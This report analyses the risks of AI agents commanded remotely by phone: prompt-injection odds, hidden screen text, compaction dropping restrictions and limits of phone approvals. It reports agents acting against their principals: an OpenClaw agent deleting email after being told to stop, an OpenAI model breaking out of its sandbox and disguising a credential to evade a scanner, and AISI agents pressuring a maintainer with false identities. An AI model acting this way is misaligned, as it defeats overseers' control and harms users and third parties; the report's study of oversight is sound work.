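Here *p* is the chance that one hostile text succeeds. Suppose the agent reads 50 messages a day, one in 1,000 contains a serious attack, and *p* is 1 per cent. These numbers are invented. The agent then reads 0.05 hostile texts a day, so the operator can expect one successful attack in 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. If a fraudster singles her out and sends ten hostile messages a day, she can expect one every ten days, even though the model is equally robust in both cases.

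For a determined attacker, the more relevant question is whether at least one of *n* attempts succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance and the attempts are independent, the probability is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 1 − 0.37, or about 63 per cent.

However, the attempts are probably not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a different test of Opus 4.5, using attacks that Gray Swan considered very strong. A single attempt succeeded in 4.7 per cent of cases. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6 and 63 per cent. The attacks evidently succeeded early in some situations and almost never in others.

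The July results for computer use are even more uneven. Opus 5 without safeguards failed in about 15 of 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If the failures had been spread at random, about nine scenarios would have had at least one. An operator's risk is therefore much higher or lower than the average suggests, depending on whether their work resembles that scenario or the other 13.

Attack attempts can also resemble one another. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers in Canada, China and Sweden compared two automated attack tools. One tool collected 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a small model on each collection, then tested it against unfamiliar attacks. The model trained on the larger collection was hijacked on 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the other.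 They believe the tools kept rewording a few successful tricks, so thousands of attempts may contain only a handful of distinct ideas. The test was small, but three of the four set-ups showed the same pattern.

So the 63 per cent estimate is too high for an attacker who sends the same trick 100 times, but it may be too low for one who learns from each failure, because his chance of success rises with each attempt.

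### Would a watching person have helped?

If the operator had been at her desk, she might have seen the agent address a message to a stranger and stopped it in time. She would have been less likely to notice the instruction to send it, because an agent can read text that a person can't see.

*(A)I Sees What You Don't*, a July 2026 study by Zidong Zhang and colleagues, tested five open-source frameworks in which a model operates an Android phone from screenshots: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. The researchers laid a line of text over the phone's screen at 2 to 20 per cent opacity. According to The Hacker News, all six models they tested could read the faintest version in at least 18 of 20 trials. The paper puts that version below what people typically notice. Screenshots also include the areas hidden behind a phone's rounded corners, and all five frameworks picked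 up text from there.

The trials tested whether the agent could read the text, and an agent that reads an instruction may still refuse to follow it. The faint text was a neutral sentence, and the corner test was a success if the agent recognised the words. The measured attacks also required a malicious app on the phone and a debugging connection that ordinary users rarely turn on. Zhang knew of no case where such attacks had been used outside the laboratory.

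Pluto found that Claude's browser tool removes most hidden text when it extracts the words from a page. But the agent also looks at screenshots, and the filter would not catch words inside an image. A desktop agent that works from screenshots could have the same weakness.

A person can still judge what the agent does. In another test, a false login screen covered a real app, and the agents typed in the password in all 100 trials. Someone watching might have wondered why the app was asking for it. In a further test, text that the model typed on the phone ran as a command on the computer controlling the phone, because the framework passed it on without proper checks. With four of the five frameworks, a harmless test program started on the computer in 20 of 20 trials. An operator watching only the phone would not have seen it start.

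Having the operator at the screen is therefore a partial defence. They can stop visible actions that look wrong and take a few seconds, but can do little about hidden instructions or actions that finish instantly.

### What absence adds

An absent operator loses even that chance and usually sees only the agent's final report, which attackers can also falsify. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a public competition in which an attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no trace of it in the agent's reply. They required concealment because users tend to read only that reply. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model.

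After a successful attack on a Dispatch task, the operator's phone could show an accurate note that the accountant has the spreadsheet. She might not learn that the bank messages had leaked until someone misused them.

When the operator is away, instructions planted in the agent's memory or heartbeat checklist also have more time to take effect. Palo Alto Networks argues that lasting memory is a fourth ingredient of the trifecta, because an attacker can deliver an instruction in harmless-looking pieces that the agent combines weeks later. According to its January 2026 account, OpenClaw stored web text, the operator's commands and the output of skills without marking which was which. Palo Alto Networks bases its argument on the design and reports no test of such a delayed attack.

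Scheduled tasks are exposed in the same way. A rule planted in October can redirect the monthly spreadsheet in December, even if the operator has since deleted the hostile e-mail.

### Is injection alone a vulnerability?

Security researchers disagree about whether a successful prompt injection is a flaw in the product. In September 2026, OpenClaw listed "prompt-injection-only chains" among the reports it closes without action, unless the attacker also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox.

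OpenClaw advises assuming that someone will manipulate the model, so it considers its code to be working correctly if the code enforces the limits the operator has set. It also intends commands to run without an approval prompt by default for a single trusted operator, so an injected command that runs this way doesn't break any rule.

The policy also has a practical justification. OpenClaw's developers don't make the models, and patching OpenClaw's code can't train a model to refuse cleverly worded instructions in an invoice. If every working trick counted as a vulnerability, attackers could keep rewording the same trick and researchers could keep reporting it. The developers do accept reports about how OpenClaw itself handles text, and five of the 190 advisories from early 2026 were about this.

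Palo Alto Networks' criticism of OpenClaw also applies to the closure rule, though the company doesn't discuss the rule. It says OpenClaw has no enforceable boundary between untrusted content and powerful tools, so a web page can influence the agent's actions without any policy check. If that is right, OpenClaw's test is too easy to pass, because on a default installation the attacker may have no policy or sandbox to bypass. Defaults that give the agent more freedom would then reduce the number of attacks that count as vulnerabilities.

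Other vendors have different policies. Microsoft also holds that a language model is not a security boundary, but in 2026 it issued two official vulnerability records and a fix after output from a model reached the command line through its Semantic Kernel framework. It blamed the code that trusted the model. Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack its newest models directly, and in July 2026 it was preparing such a programme for Opus 5.

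OpenClaw's rule is a reasonable way to sort reports, since it separates what the developers can repair from what they can't. But the critics have the better argument about defaults, which the developers do control. A problem classed as "not a vulnerability" can still be dangerous to an operator. No advisory will warn her about it and no update will fix it, so she has to restrict the agent herself before she leaves.

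## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking?

An agent can empty a folder or send a file to the wrong person without an attacker being involved. The operator can get a result she didn't want even when her order is genuine, the e-mails are harmless and the login is secure.

### Four kinds of failure

The agent can misread the order. Suppose the operator writes "tidy up the invoices when you're done", meaning that the agent should sort them into folders by month. The agent instead deletes the invoices it has already copied into the spreadsheet. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes a similar case, in which OpenClaw takes "organize" to include deleting old e-mails and never asks the user. The paper gives no source for the incident, so it is only an illustration.

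The agent can also understand the order but be mistaken about what is on the machine. Suppose the operator asks it to delete the duplicate invoice folder. It finds two folders with identical contents and empties one, but the second folder was only a link to the first, so the only copy of the invoices is gone. Ash made a similar mistake in the Discord study when it reset its mail setup to destroy an e-mail, which remained on the provider's server.

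An agent can lose a restriction partway through a task. Suppose the operator says in the morning that nothing may go to the accountant until she has checked the totals. After the agent has worked through two hundred e-mails, her instruction is no longer in its context, and it sends the accountant the unchecked spreadsheet.

Finally, the agent can knowingly exceed what the operator authorised. She has told it to use only the mailbox, but one supplier keeps its invoices on a website that needs a login. The agent finds the password in her notes and signs in. "Knowingly" here means that the agent mentions the limit in its reasoning or comments before exceeding it, and implies nothing about consciousness.

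An operator on a train may be unable to tell these failures apart, because her phone shows only a finished task or a missing file. But they need different remedies. The agent could prevent the misreading by asking her a question, and could save the invoices by checking the folders more closely. Repeating a restriction helps an agent that has lost it, but not one that has read it and gone ahead anyway.

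### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems do what people intend. For weeks, OpenClaw sorted a small test inbox for her and did it well. In February 2026 she gave it her real one. According to her posts on X, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to".

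Yue's real inbox was far larger than the test inbox. The conversation grew too long for the model, so OpenClaw compressed it, and by her account her instruction was lost. The agent began deleting e-mails.

Willison describes a screenshot of her attempts to stop the agent by chat. She asked what it was doing at 6:00 pm, wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and sent "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands. One was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of mail to keep, and a comment beside another described a plan to continue until all the old mail was gone.

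Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that the deletions ended when she killed all the processes on that computer. By then the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of e-mails. She asked whether it remembered her instruction, and it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." It apologised and said it had added a rule to its memory file requiring her approval before any bulk operation.

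In the earlier example of the deleted photographs, the operator lost most of her time before she noticed the problem. Yue was already watching, but her chat messages did not stop the deletions, which went on until she reached the host.

The cause is less certain than the sequence of events. Before the incident, Yue had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she later wondered whether she had missed one. A leftover instruction could have encouraged the agent to act without her approval. The agent also claimed to remember the rule, which fits badly with the idea that it had lost the rule. But this claim is weak evidence, because Yue's question had just restated the rule and a model can write a plausible confession from the question alone.

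The incident shows that this kind of failure can happen, even to a specialist, but not how often it does. It also shows that weeks of good results on a small inbox were a poor guide to a large one. Press accounts, such as the one in Fortune (2026), rely on what Yue wrote, so they don't independently confirm her explanation. Researchers had to reproduce the effect to find out whether compression can cause it.

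### How an agent loses an instruction

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is called its context window and is measured in tokens, which are fragments of words. As a session approaches the limit, the program around the model usually performs context compaction, in which it has the model summarize the work so far and then replaces the old conversation with the summary.

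Compaction is more likely to preserve the task than its restrictions. The summary describes the goal, the progress and the next steps because the agent needs these to continue. If the summary leaves out an e-mail, the agent can reread it in the mailbox. But an instruction such as "wait for my approval" may exist only in the conversation, in which case the agent can't recover it if the summary omits it.

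*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an inbox experiment based on Yue's case. The researchers gave an agent tools to list, read and delete e-mails, asked it for suggestions, and told it not to act until the user said so. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights model from OpenAI. Once the conversation exceeded 100,000 tokens, they compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion.

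Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted e-mails without approval in 30 of them. Only 25 of the 100 summaries still included the restriction. The agent deleted e-mails in 28 of the 75 sessions that had lost the restriction (about 37 per cent) and in 2 of the 25 that still had it (8 per cent).

When the researchers repeated the restriction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted e-mails in 13 sessions. One reason may be that a summary can change the task as well as omit a rule. In one session, the request for suggestions had become a task to delete advertising and spam. The 100 sessions combined 20 random starts with five wordings of the message to continue, so they provide less evidence than 100 independent trials.

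*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models in invented office scenarios. Each scenario stated a rule, such as a ban on e-mailing addresses outside the company, added unrelated work, and then requested something the rule forbade. No model broke the rule while it was still in their context. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 0 per cent for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

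Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing a social security number. Models already tend to refuse to break these norms because of their training. An operator's own restrictions are mostly of the organisation-specific kind, since a model could not learn from its training that she wants to check this month's totals.

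Chen also had one model write the summary and another continue from it. GLM-5.1 rarely broke the rules after its own summaries, but broke them in 53 per cent of cases when it worked from DeepSeek's. The summary therefore mattered more than the model that acted on it.

Where the user states the rule also matters. Violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message, a block of instructions that the software keeps through compaction, but they rose by 45 points when it was a memory entry within the conversation. The rule that Yue's agent saved would therefore help only if OpenClaw gave the model the memory file again after each compaction.

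These rates are high because Chen used very short summaries. The violation rate was 28 per cent with 15-word summaries and 7 per cent with summaries of up to 300 words.

Stronger models also lose restrictions during compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on long programming and research tasks. One set of tasks had three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. On average, the first compaction summary left out about one of the three rules, and by the tenth about two were missing.

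Earlier compaction had little effect on task scores for the two models with the largest context windows and enough compactions to judge. The agent could rebuild most of what it needed from its own files. A good result is therefore not evidence that the agent kept to the restrictions. An operator who checks only the finished spreadsheet could find every total correct and not know that the agent had ignored her instruction to leave the original e-mails alone.

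Salle and colleagues found the same imbalance in records of real people working with programming agents. Compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build.

Software can reduce the loss by storing restrictions separately and adding them back after each summary. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a small model that did this retained over 90 per cent of the restrictions, compared with an average of 17 per cent for ordinary summaries. This doesn't guarantee that the model will follow a restriction, but it does mean the model reads it before acting.

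### When agents step over a limit they know about

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. During a test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack. The public project it was working on asked contributors to submit results on GitHub, and the model followed the project's instructions instead. A sandbox blocked GitHub, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and submitted its work publicly.

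This began as a conflict between an instruction from the model's operator and one in material the model had read. Nobody had planted the second instruction to deceive it. A desktop agent could face a similar conflict if its operator tells it to save the invoices on her computer and a supplier's ordinary e-mail asks customers to confirm them through a website.

OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. As with the spreadsheet sent to the wrong address, the first action did most of the harm.

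In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised the credential it was using and wrote in its comments and reasoning that it did this to get past the scanner. This shows that the model knowingly exceeded its authority and had not just forgotten a rule, so a reminder might not have prevented it.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable on its own. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

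In one of the missed actions, the model tried to clear some stuck programs with a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end. The command timed out before it ran. If it had run on a home computer, it could have closed the operator's other programs and destroyed her unsaved work.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported more serious behaviour in August 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber security challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

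| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, but he refused. AISI found no resulting harm. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team detected it on 28 July, when unusual traffic triggered an alert, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI later acknowledged that it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

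The figure of 10 in 122 comes from cyber tests in which AISI asked agents to break into a simulated network, gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It is therefore not an estimate of how often a household agent would exceed its authority. Even the rate for these tests is uncertain, because most of the actions belonged to one line of activity by a single agent.

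It is also unclear how far the agents knew they had gone beyond their task. AISI had not specifically told them to leave outsiders alone, and it could not establish when they understood that their actions affected the real world. Errors in some task descriptions led the agents to believe they could not succeed within the intended limits. AISI thinks such near-impossible tasks encourage models to break rules, though some agents broke them even when the task was solvable.

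An operator can create a milder version of the same problem by accident. If she asks for fourteen invoices but has given the agent access to only thirteen, it must either report that it can't reach the last one or find a way around the restriction. Telling it in advance to leave out anything it can't reach would remove some of the pressure to find a workaround.

### What is known about ordinary tasks?

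The inbox experiment is the closest of these studies to what people ask a desktop agent to do, but it measured only one kind of mistake with one model. The 30 per cent figure applies after a compaction in a deliberately long session, so it is not a failure rate for inbox tasks in general.

According to Zheng and colleagues, a safety audit of Clawdbot, as OpenClaw was then called, found safe behaviour in 58.9 per cent of cases overall and in none where the user's intention was ambiguous. Without the audit's test cases, it is hard to know how either figure applies to everyday use.

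To measure unrequested actions properly, researchers would need to compare the computer and its connected accounts before and after an ordinary task, then count every change that nobody asked for. A score for completing the task is not enough, because an agent that fills in a spreadsheet correctly but also deletes the original invoices would get full marks.

### Short orders in an endless conversation

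Commanding an agent from a phone could make some of these failures more likely, but this is an inference. None of these studies compared commands sent from a phone with those given at a desk, and none tested Dispatch.

People often write less on a phone. An operator might type "do the invoices like last time" and leave out which folder she means or whether the agent may overwrite last month's spreadsheet. The agent then has to decide for itself. The audit's result for ambiguous orders is consistent with this, although an order's length doesn't determine whether it is ambiguous.

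The agent may also lose instructions as the conversation grows. Dispatch's single thread will eventually outgrow any context window, so the software has to leave something out, and in 2026 Anthropic gave users no way to start a new thread. A restriction from October might have to be kept through many summaries to still apply when the agent handles the December invoices. The parent agent would also have to pass the restriction on to each child session.

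That design may also help, because a separate session for each task is shorter than the whole thread. In one of the tests by Wang and colleagues, summaries retained up to about 90 per cent of restrictions at 10,000 tokens but far fewer at 100,000. The context that Dispatch keeps from earlier tasks could also prevent misreadings. It is probably safest to repeat an important restriction in every order that depends on it, even though the agent has already received it.

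### Do newer models make fewer of these mistakes?

Some evidence suggests that they can. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and that training on this weakness made a model follow its instructions for longer. OpenAI saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access to its internal model. In Chen's tests, Gemini-3.5-flash and GLM-5.1 almost always followed the rules after compaction.

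Larger context windows should also help, because fewer compactions mean fewer chances to lose a restriction. When Salle and colleagues raised the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, OpenAI's models compacted no more than about twice per run, down from 15 to 28 times.

OpenAI's evidence has limits. It published no failure rates, it replayed a small number of situations it already knew about, and it evaluated its own product. The improvement also came from retraining and monitoring together, so an operator who gets the newer model without the monitor may not see the same improvement.

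The claim that newer models ask more often has less support. OpenAI reports that earlier models stopped at a blocked sandbox and returned to the user, while the newer model kept looking for a way out. AISI also names persistence as a cause of its agents' behavior. Better models will probably misread fewer orders and lose fewer restrictions, but an agent that tries harder to finish the invoices may also be less likely to stop and ask when something is in its way.

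## Does approval by phone work as oversight?

The program around the model issues permission prompts and holds certain actions until a person allows or refuses them, so this check doesn't rely on the model to stop and ask. When the operator is away, permission relay forwards these prompts to a phone or chat app and returns the answer to the host.

### How permission relay works in Claude Code

Suppose the operator has connected Telegram to a Claude Code session at home and set the session to require approval before it acts. The agent has filled in the spreadsheet, and its next step is to run a command that moves the fourteen invoices to an archive folder. Claude Code opens a prompt in the terminal at home and waits.

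If the Telegram plugin supports permission relay, it receives the same prompt. In November 2026, Anthropic described four steps:

1. Claude Code creates a short request ID and passes it to the plugin with details of the action.
2. The plugin sends the ID and the details to the chat.
3. The operator replies "yes" or "no", followed by the ID.
4. The plugin passes her answer to Claude Code, which acts on it only if that ID belongs to a prompt still waiting for an answer.

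The prompt at home stays open while the operator decides by phone, and the first answer counts. If someone at home refuses before the operator's approval arrives, Claude Code drops the remote request. If the operator's answer arrives first, the prompt at home closes. A hasty answer from either place can therefore override a more careful one that arrives later.

The ID is five letters long and never uses "l", which is easy to misread on a phone. This allows about 9.8 million (25^5) IDs. If an ID comes up twice in a session, Claude Code ignores any chat reply that carries it, so that an answer to one prompt can't approve another. Each verdict applies to only one action.

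The plugin recognizes an approval only in a set format. If the operator types "approve it" without the ID, the plugin passes her words to Claude as an ordinary message. If she mistypes the ID, Claude Code discards her answer without telling her. The prompt stays open in both cases, and she may believe she has dealt with it.

The relay covers prompts for tool use, such as running a command or editing a file. Prompts about trusting a project or connecting a new tool server appear only in the host's terminal, so an absent operator can't answer them.

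The relayed text became more complete during 2026. In May, Anthropic truncated the tool's arguments to 200 characters, which could hide the end of a long command. By November, newer versions relayed up to 3,500 characters of each argument, or the start and end of longer ones. They also neutralised invisible characters and masked API keys and access tokens with recognisable formats. They never masked the file path or web address that the operator was approving. An ordinary password would still appear.

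The operator may still not see the command itself. The plugin determines which details appear, and the sample code in Anthropic's May documentation showed only the tool's name and a description. Claude normally writes the description for a command, so with that code, the only summary the operator reads would come from the agent she is reviewing.

### Who can say yes?

Anyone on the sender allowlist can approve actions as well as give orders, so Anthropic advises operators to add only people they trust with both.

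Suppose the operator has added her accountant so that he can request the spreadsheet. If the plugin posts a permission prompt in a chat he can read, he can see the ID and use it to approve the action. He could also approve an action he requested himself, because Claude Code doesn't require a second person to approve it.

An intruder who hijacks the operator's Telegram account can answer the agent's permission prompts. The prompts can protect the operator from the agent's mistakes and from instructions hidden in an e-mail, but they offer little protection from that intruder.

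### Approvals in Codex and Dispatch

Codex sends approval requests to the ChatGPT app, where the operator can check the agent's output, then allow, refuse or redirect the work. According to OpenAI, the host's sandbox and approval settings still apply, so the same actions need approval wherever she is.

Approval requests can fail to reach the phone. In June 2026, OpenAI advised users who didn't see a request to check the account, then scan the QR code again or restart the setup from the host. An operator who is away from home can check the account but can't scan the QR code, because it appears on the host's screen.

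In the Dispatch logs that Pluto Security examined in March 2026, a folder request has its own identifier, the operator's answer follows, and the host then adds the folder to the agent's session. The answer applied to one request, but it gave the agent access to a whole folder, so the agent could read or change many files without another prompt. The 30-minute permission for computer use was even broader.

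Pluto also worried that people get used to approving requests, and thought the lack of context on a phone would make this worse. That was one firm's observation of one version, and Pluto didn't measure how people responded to the requests.

### What a useful approval needs

"Allow access to Documents?" and "Send October-invoices.xlsx to this address?" are both permission prompts, but the operator can judge the second much better.

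A useful prompt shows the exact action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributed 31 of them partly to prompts that told the user too little, because they showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script can look routine while the script contains code that the user never sees.

The operator also needs enough context to judge the action. Copying her suppliers' bank details into a file may be harmless, and e-mailing a file to a new address may be too, but an agent that does both with the same file has leaked the details. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a study of this problem with 80 volunteers and 960 approval decisions. Its four designs for approval prompts ranged from a conventional request to one that linked the action to earlier steps and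 their combined consequences.

Some of that context should come from outside the agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) includes "an independent basis for judgment" among the conditions for effective oversight. For instance, the program could count the files a command would delete, instead of asking the model to describe the command.

The system has to verify that the operator is the one answering and apply her answer only to the action she was asked about. If she approves an e-mail to the accountant and the agent changes the address, her approval should no longer count. The system must also ask before the agent acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that asking after an irreversible action only notifies the operator and gives her no control over it.

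Finally, silence should lead to a safe result.

Banks already meet several of these requirements. Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a customer who makes a remote electronic payment normally sees the amount and the payee. The bank checks two independent proofs of identity, such as her registered phone and a fingerprint. The resulting code is valid only for that amount and payee, so it stops working if a fraudster changes either.

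OpenID's Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a more general standard. A program asks an identity provider, the service that handles the user's login, to contact her on a separate device. If she confirms there, the program receives an access token. Each request has its own ID and an expiry time. The program can add a short "binding message" that appears on both devices, so the user can check that she is confirming the right request. The provider can also require a secret user code before it contacts her, which makes it harder for a stranger to flood her with requests.

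With CIBA, approving a risky action could require a login separate from the operator's chat account. Someone who hijacked her Telegram account could still send an order but couldn't approve it. But the binding message is optional, and an access token may permit more than one action, so the agent's developer would have to tie each token to the exact command.

| Requirement | Permission relay (November 2026) | Dispatch (March 2026) | EU bank payment | CIBA |
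|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Tool, description and arguments, if the plugin displays them | A folder's name, for folder requests | Amount and payee | A short message, if the program supplies one |
| Context | Whatever the operator remembers from the chat | Little, according to Pluto | The customer usually knows the purchase | Depends on the program |
| Verified approver | Anyone who can reply through the channel | Whoever uses the operator's Claude app | The customer, with two proofs of identity | The user, by the provider's chosen method |
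| Answer bound to the action | Yes, by request ID | To a folder, or to 30 minutes of computer use | Yes, by amount and payee | To one request, though the token may allow more |
| No answer | The session waits | The order may stall | No payment | The request expires |

A payment is easier to approve by phone than most of what a desktop agent does. The amount and the recipient describe a payment almost completely, but a command that renames 300 files and deletes the duplicates can't be described as briefly and accurately. Someone who can influence what an approval prompt displays can also make it misleading.

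### When no answer comes

If the operator's train is in a tunnel, the software can wait, refuse or proceed.

Claude Code waits for the operator's answer. Waiting is safe if the agent hasn't sent an e-mail yet, but it can leave a job half done, with seven invoices in the archive and seven in the old folder. A late answer may also be out of date. If the agent proposes at two o'clock to send the spreadsheet, a supplier withdraws an invoice at three, and the operator approves at four, she has approved a file that was correct at two but no longer is.

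A system that refuses requests after a set time avoids late approvals, and the agent can continue with the parts of the task that need no permission. But the agent may look for a way around the refusal, as OpenAI's internal model did when a sandbox blocked it, so the program needs a limit for such cases. In Claude Code, an automatic reviewer can replace most permission prompts. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total, the agent has to stop and ask a person. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a session with no way to ask a person ends at that point.

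If the agent proceeds when the operator doesn't answer, a lost connection has the same effect as a "yes". The operator can choose something similar in advance by starting Claude Code with an option that skips most approval prompts. A few actions still need approval, and Anthropic recommends the option only for environments she trusts. Claude Code can also run without an interactive terminal. In that mode it disables multiple-choice questions and plan approval so that the session doesn't stall, which means the agent can't use those tools to ask her about an ambiguous order.

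If the operator doesn't answer before the time limit, the best choice depends on whether someone can undo the action. The program can reasonably go ahead with renaming files if it keeps a list of the old names. It should refuse to send bank details or empty a folder, and tell the operator what it left undone.

### What waiting costs

Suppose a task needs 12 approvals, one after another, and the operator takes 10 minutes on average to answer each. The total time is roughly:

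*total* ≈ *w* + *n* × *m*

Here *w* is the time the agent spends working, *n* is the number of prompts, and *m* is the mean reply time. The prompts add 12 × 10 = 120 minutes. If the work takes 30 minutes, the spreadsheet is ready after two and a half hours. At her desk, where she might answer in 10 seconds, the same prompts would add two minutes.

These numbers are invented, and a 10-minute average can include very uneven delays, such as eleven replies after 2 minutes each and one after 98 minutes. The calculation also assumes that the agent can do nothing else while it waits. If it could collect the 12 questions into three groups, the total wait would fall to 30 minutes.

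A ten-minute wait is long compared with the agent's usual pace. Anthropic's February 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that half of all turns in Claude Code lasted 45 seconds or less, according to the summary on jc-aiwiki. A turn is the agent's work on one user message.

In Claude Code's permission relay, each reply covers only one action, so an operator can't permit everything at the first prompt and avoid the other eleven waits, which total 110 minutes. To avoid the delays, she has to grant broad permission before she leaves home, when she doesn't yet know what the agent will try to do.

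Many users grant broad permission even without such delays. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Five per cent have rules that allow every command. Another 43 per cent have rules that allow programs such as Python, and because these programs can run almost any code, the rules permit nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed.

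In 80 of the 290 reports of file damage, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. These figures don't separate people at their desks from people on their phones. But if users give blanket permission to avoid prompts that take seconds, they are probably more tempted to do so when each prompt takes ten minutes.

### How often do people catch a dangerous action?

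Users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts according to Anthropic's engineering post on auto mode, and 97 per cent according to its August 2026 figures. Anthropic calls the problem approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the AI company Perplexity considers approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

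A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of 100 prompts are for sensible actions, a perfect reviewer approves those 97. To measure attention, researchers have to include an action that the reviewer should refuse.

Anthropic tested how 1,053 paid professional testers responded when asked to approve a dangerous command. It recruited them through a research company for what they knew as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

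Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can explain that decline, but not why more than four fifths of the commands got through early on. Many testers seem not to have examined the prompts from the start.

The result should be treated with some caution because the testers had no files of their own at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than an operator whose tax records are on the host. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic reviewer, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Still, the test was large, and a moderate difference in motivation would not easily explain such a wide gap.

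The same users were more critical of plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude presented for approval. Many may have wanted a different approach, so the figure doesn't measure how often they detected danger. It does suggest that people look more closely when one decision covers a meaningful piece of work. Amazon's Bedrock Agents service has an approval option that lets the person change an action's details or add context before it runs.

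### What experienced users do instead

In the February study, Anthropic compared Claude Code users by experience. Blockchain News reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. New users interrupted the agent in about 5 per cent of turns, and experienced users in about 9 per cent.

Experienced users seem to stop approving each step and intervene when something looks wrong. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints text from the study, cautions that part of this change may come from users adjusting the settings to their taste, since Claude Code's default at that time was to ask before each action. People who complete 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

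This pattern isn't very reassuring for an operator who is away. Interrupting works only if she follows the agent's actions and can reach it quickly. If she approves actions automatically, as the experienced users do, but puts her phone away, she gives up the prompts without doing the watching that replaced them for those users.

### Can people judge what they see?

Even attentive people may miss an agent's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a browser. Each study had 12 participants. In the first, employees of a large technology company supervised three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions.

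One task was to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, and only one of nine attempts went wrong. In that attempt, the participant had added two side dishes. The agent's log showed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, although the browser showed two. Another task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of twelve completed attempts gave a wrong result.

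For the third study, the researchers designed a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. A clearer screen on the operator's phone could likewise speed up her decisions without improving their accuracy.

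Many participants wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, which a phone lets the operator do. One said that without checking immediately, "it's hard for me to go back". Reading the whole record is an unpopular remedy. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the agent's displayed reasoning or gave up on it because it took too much time or attention.

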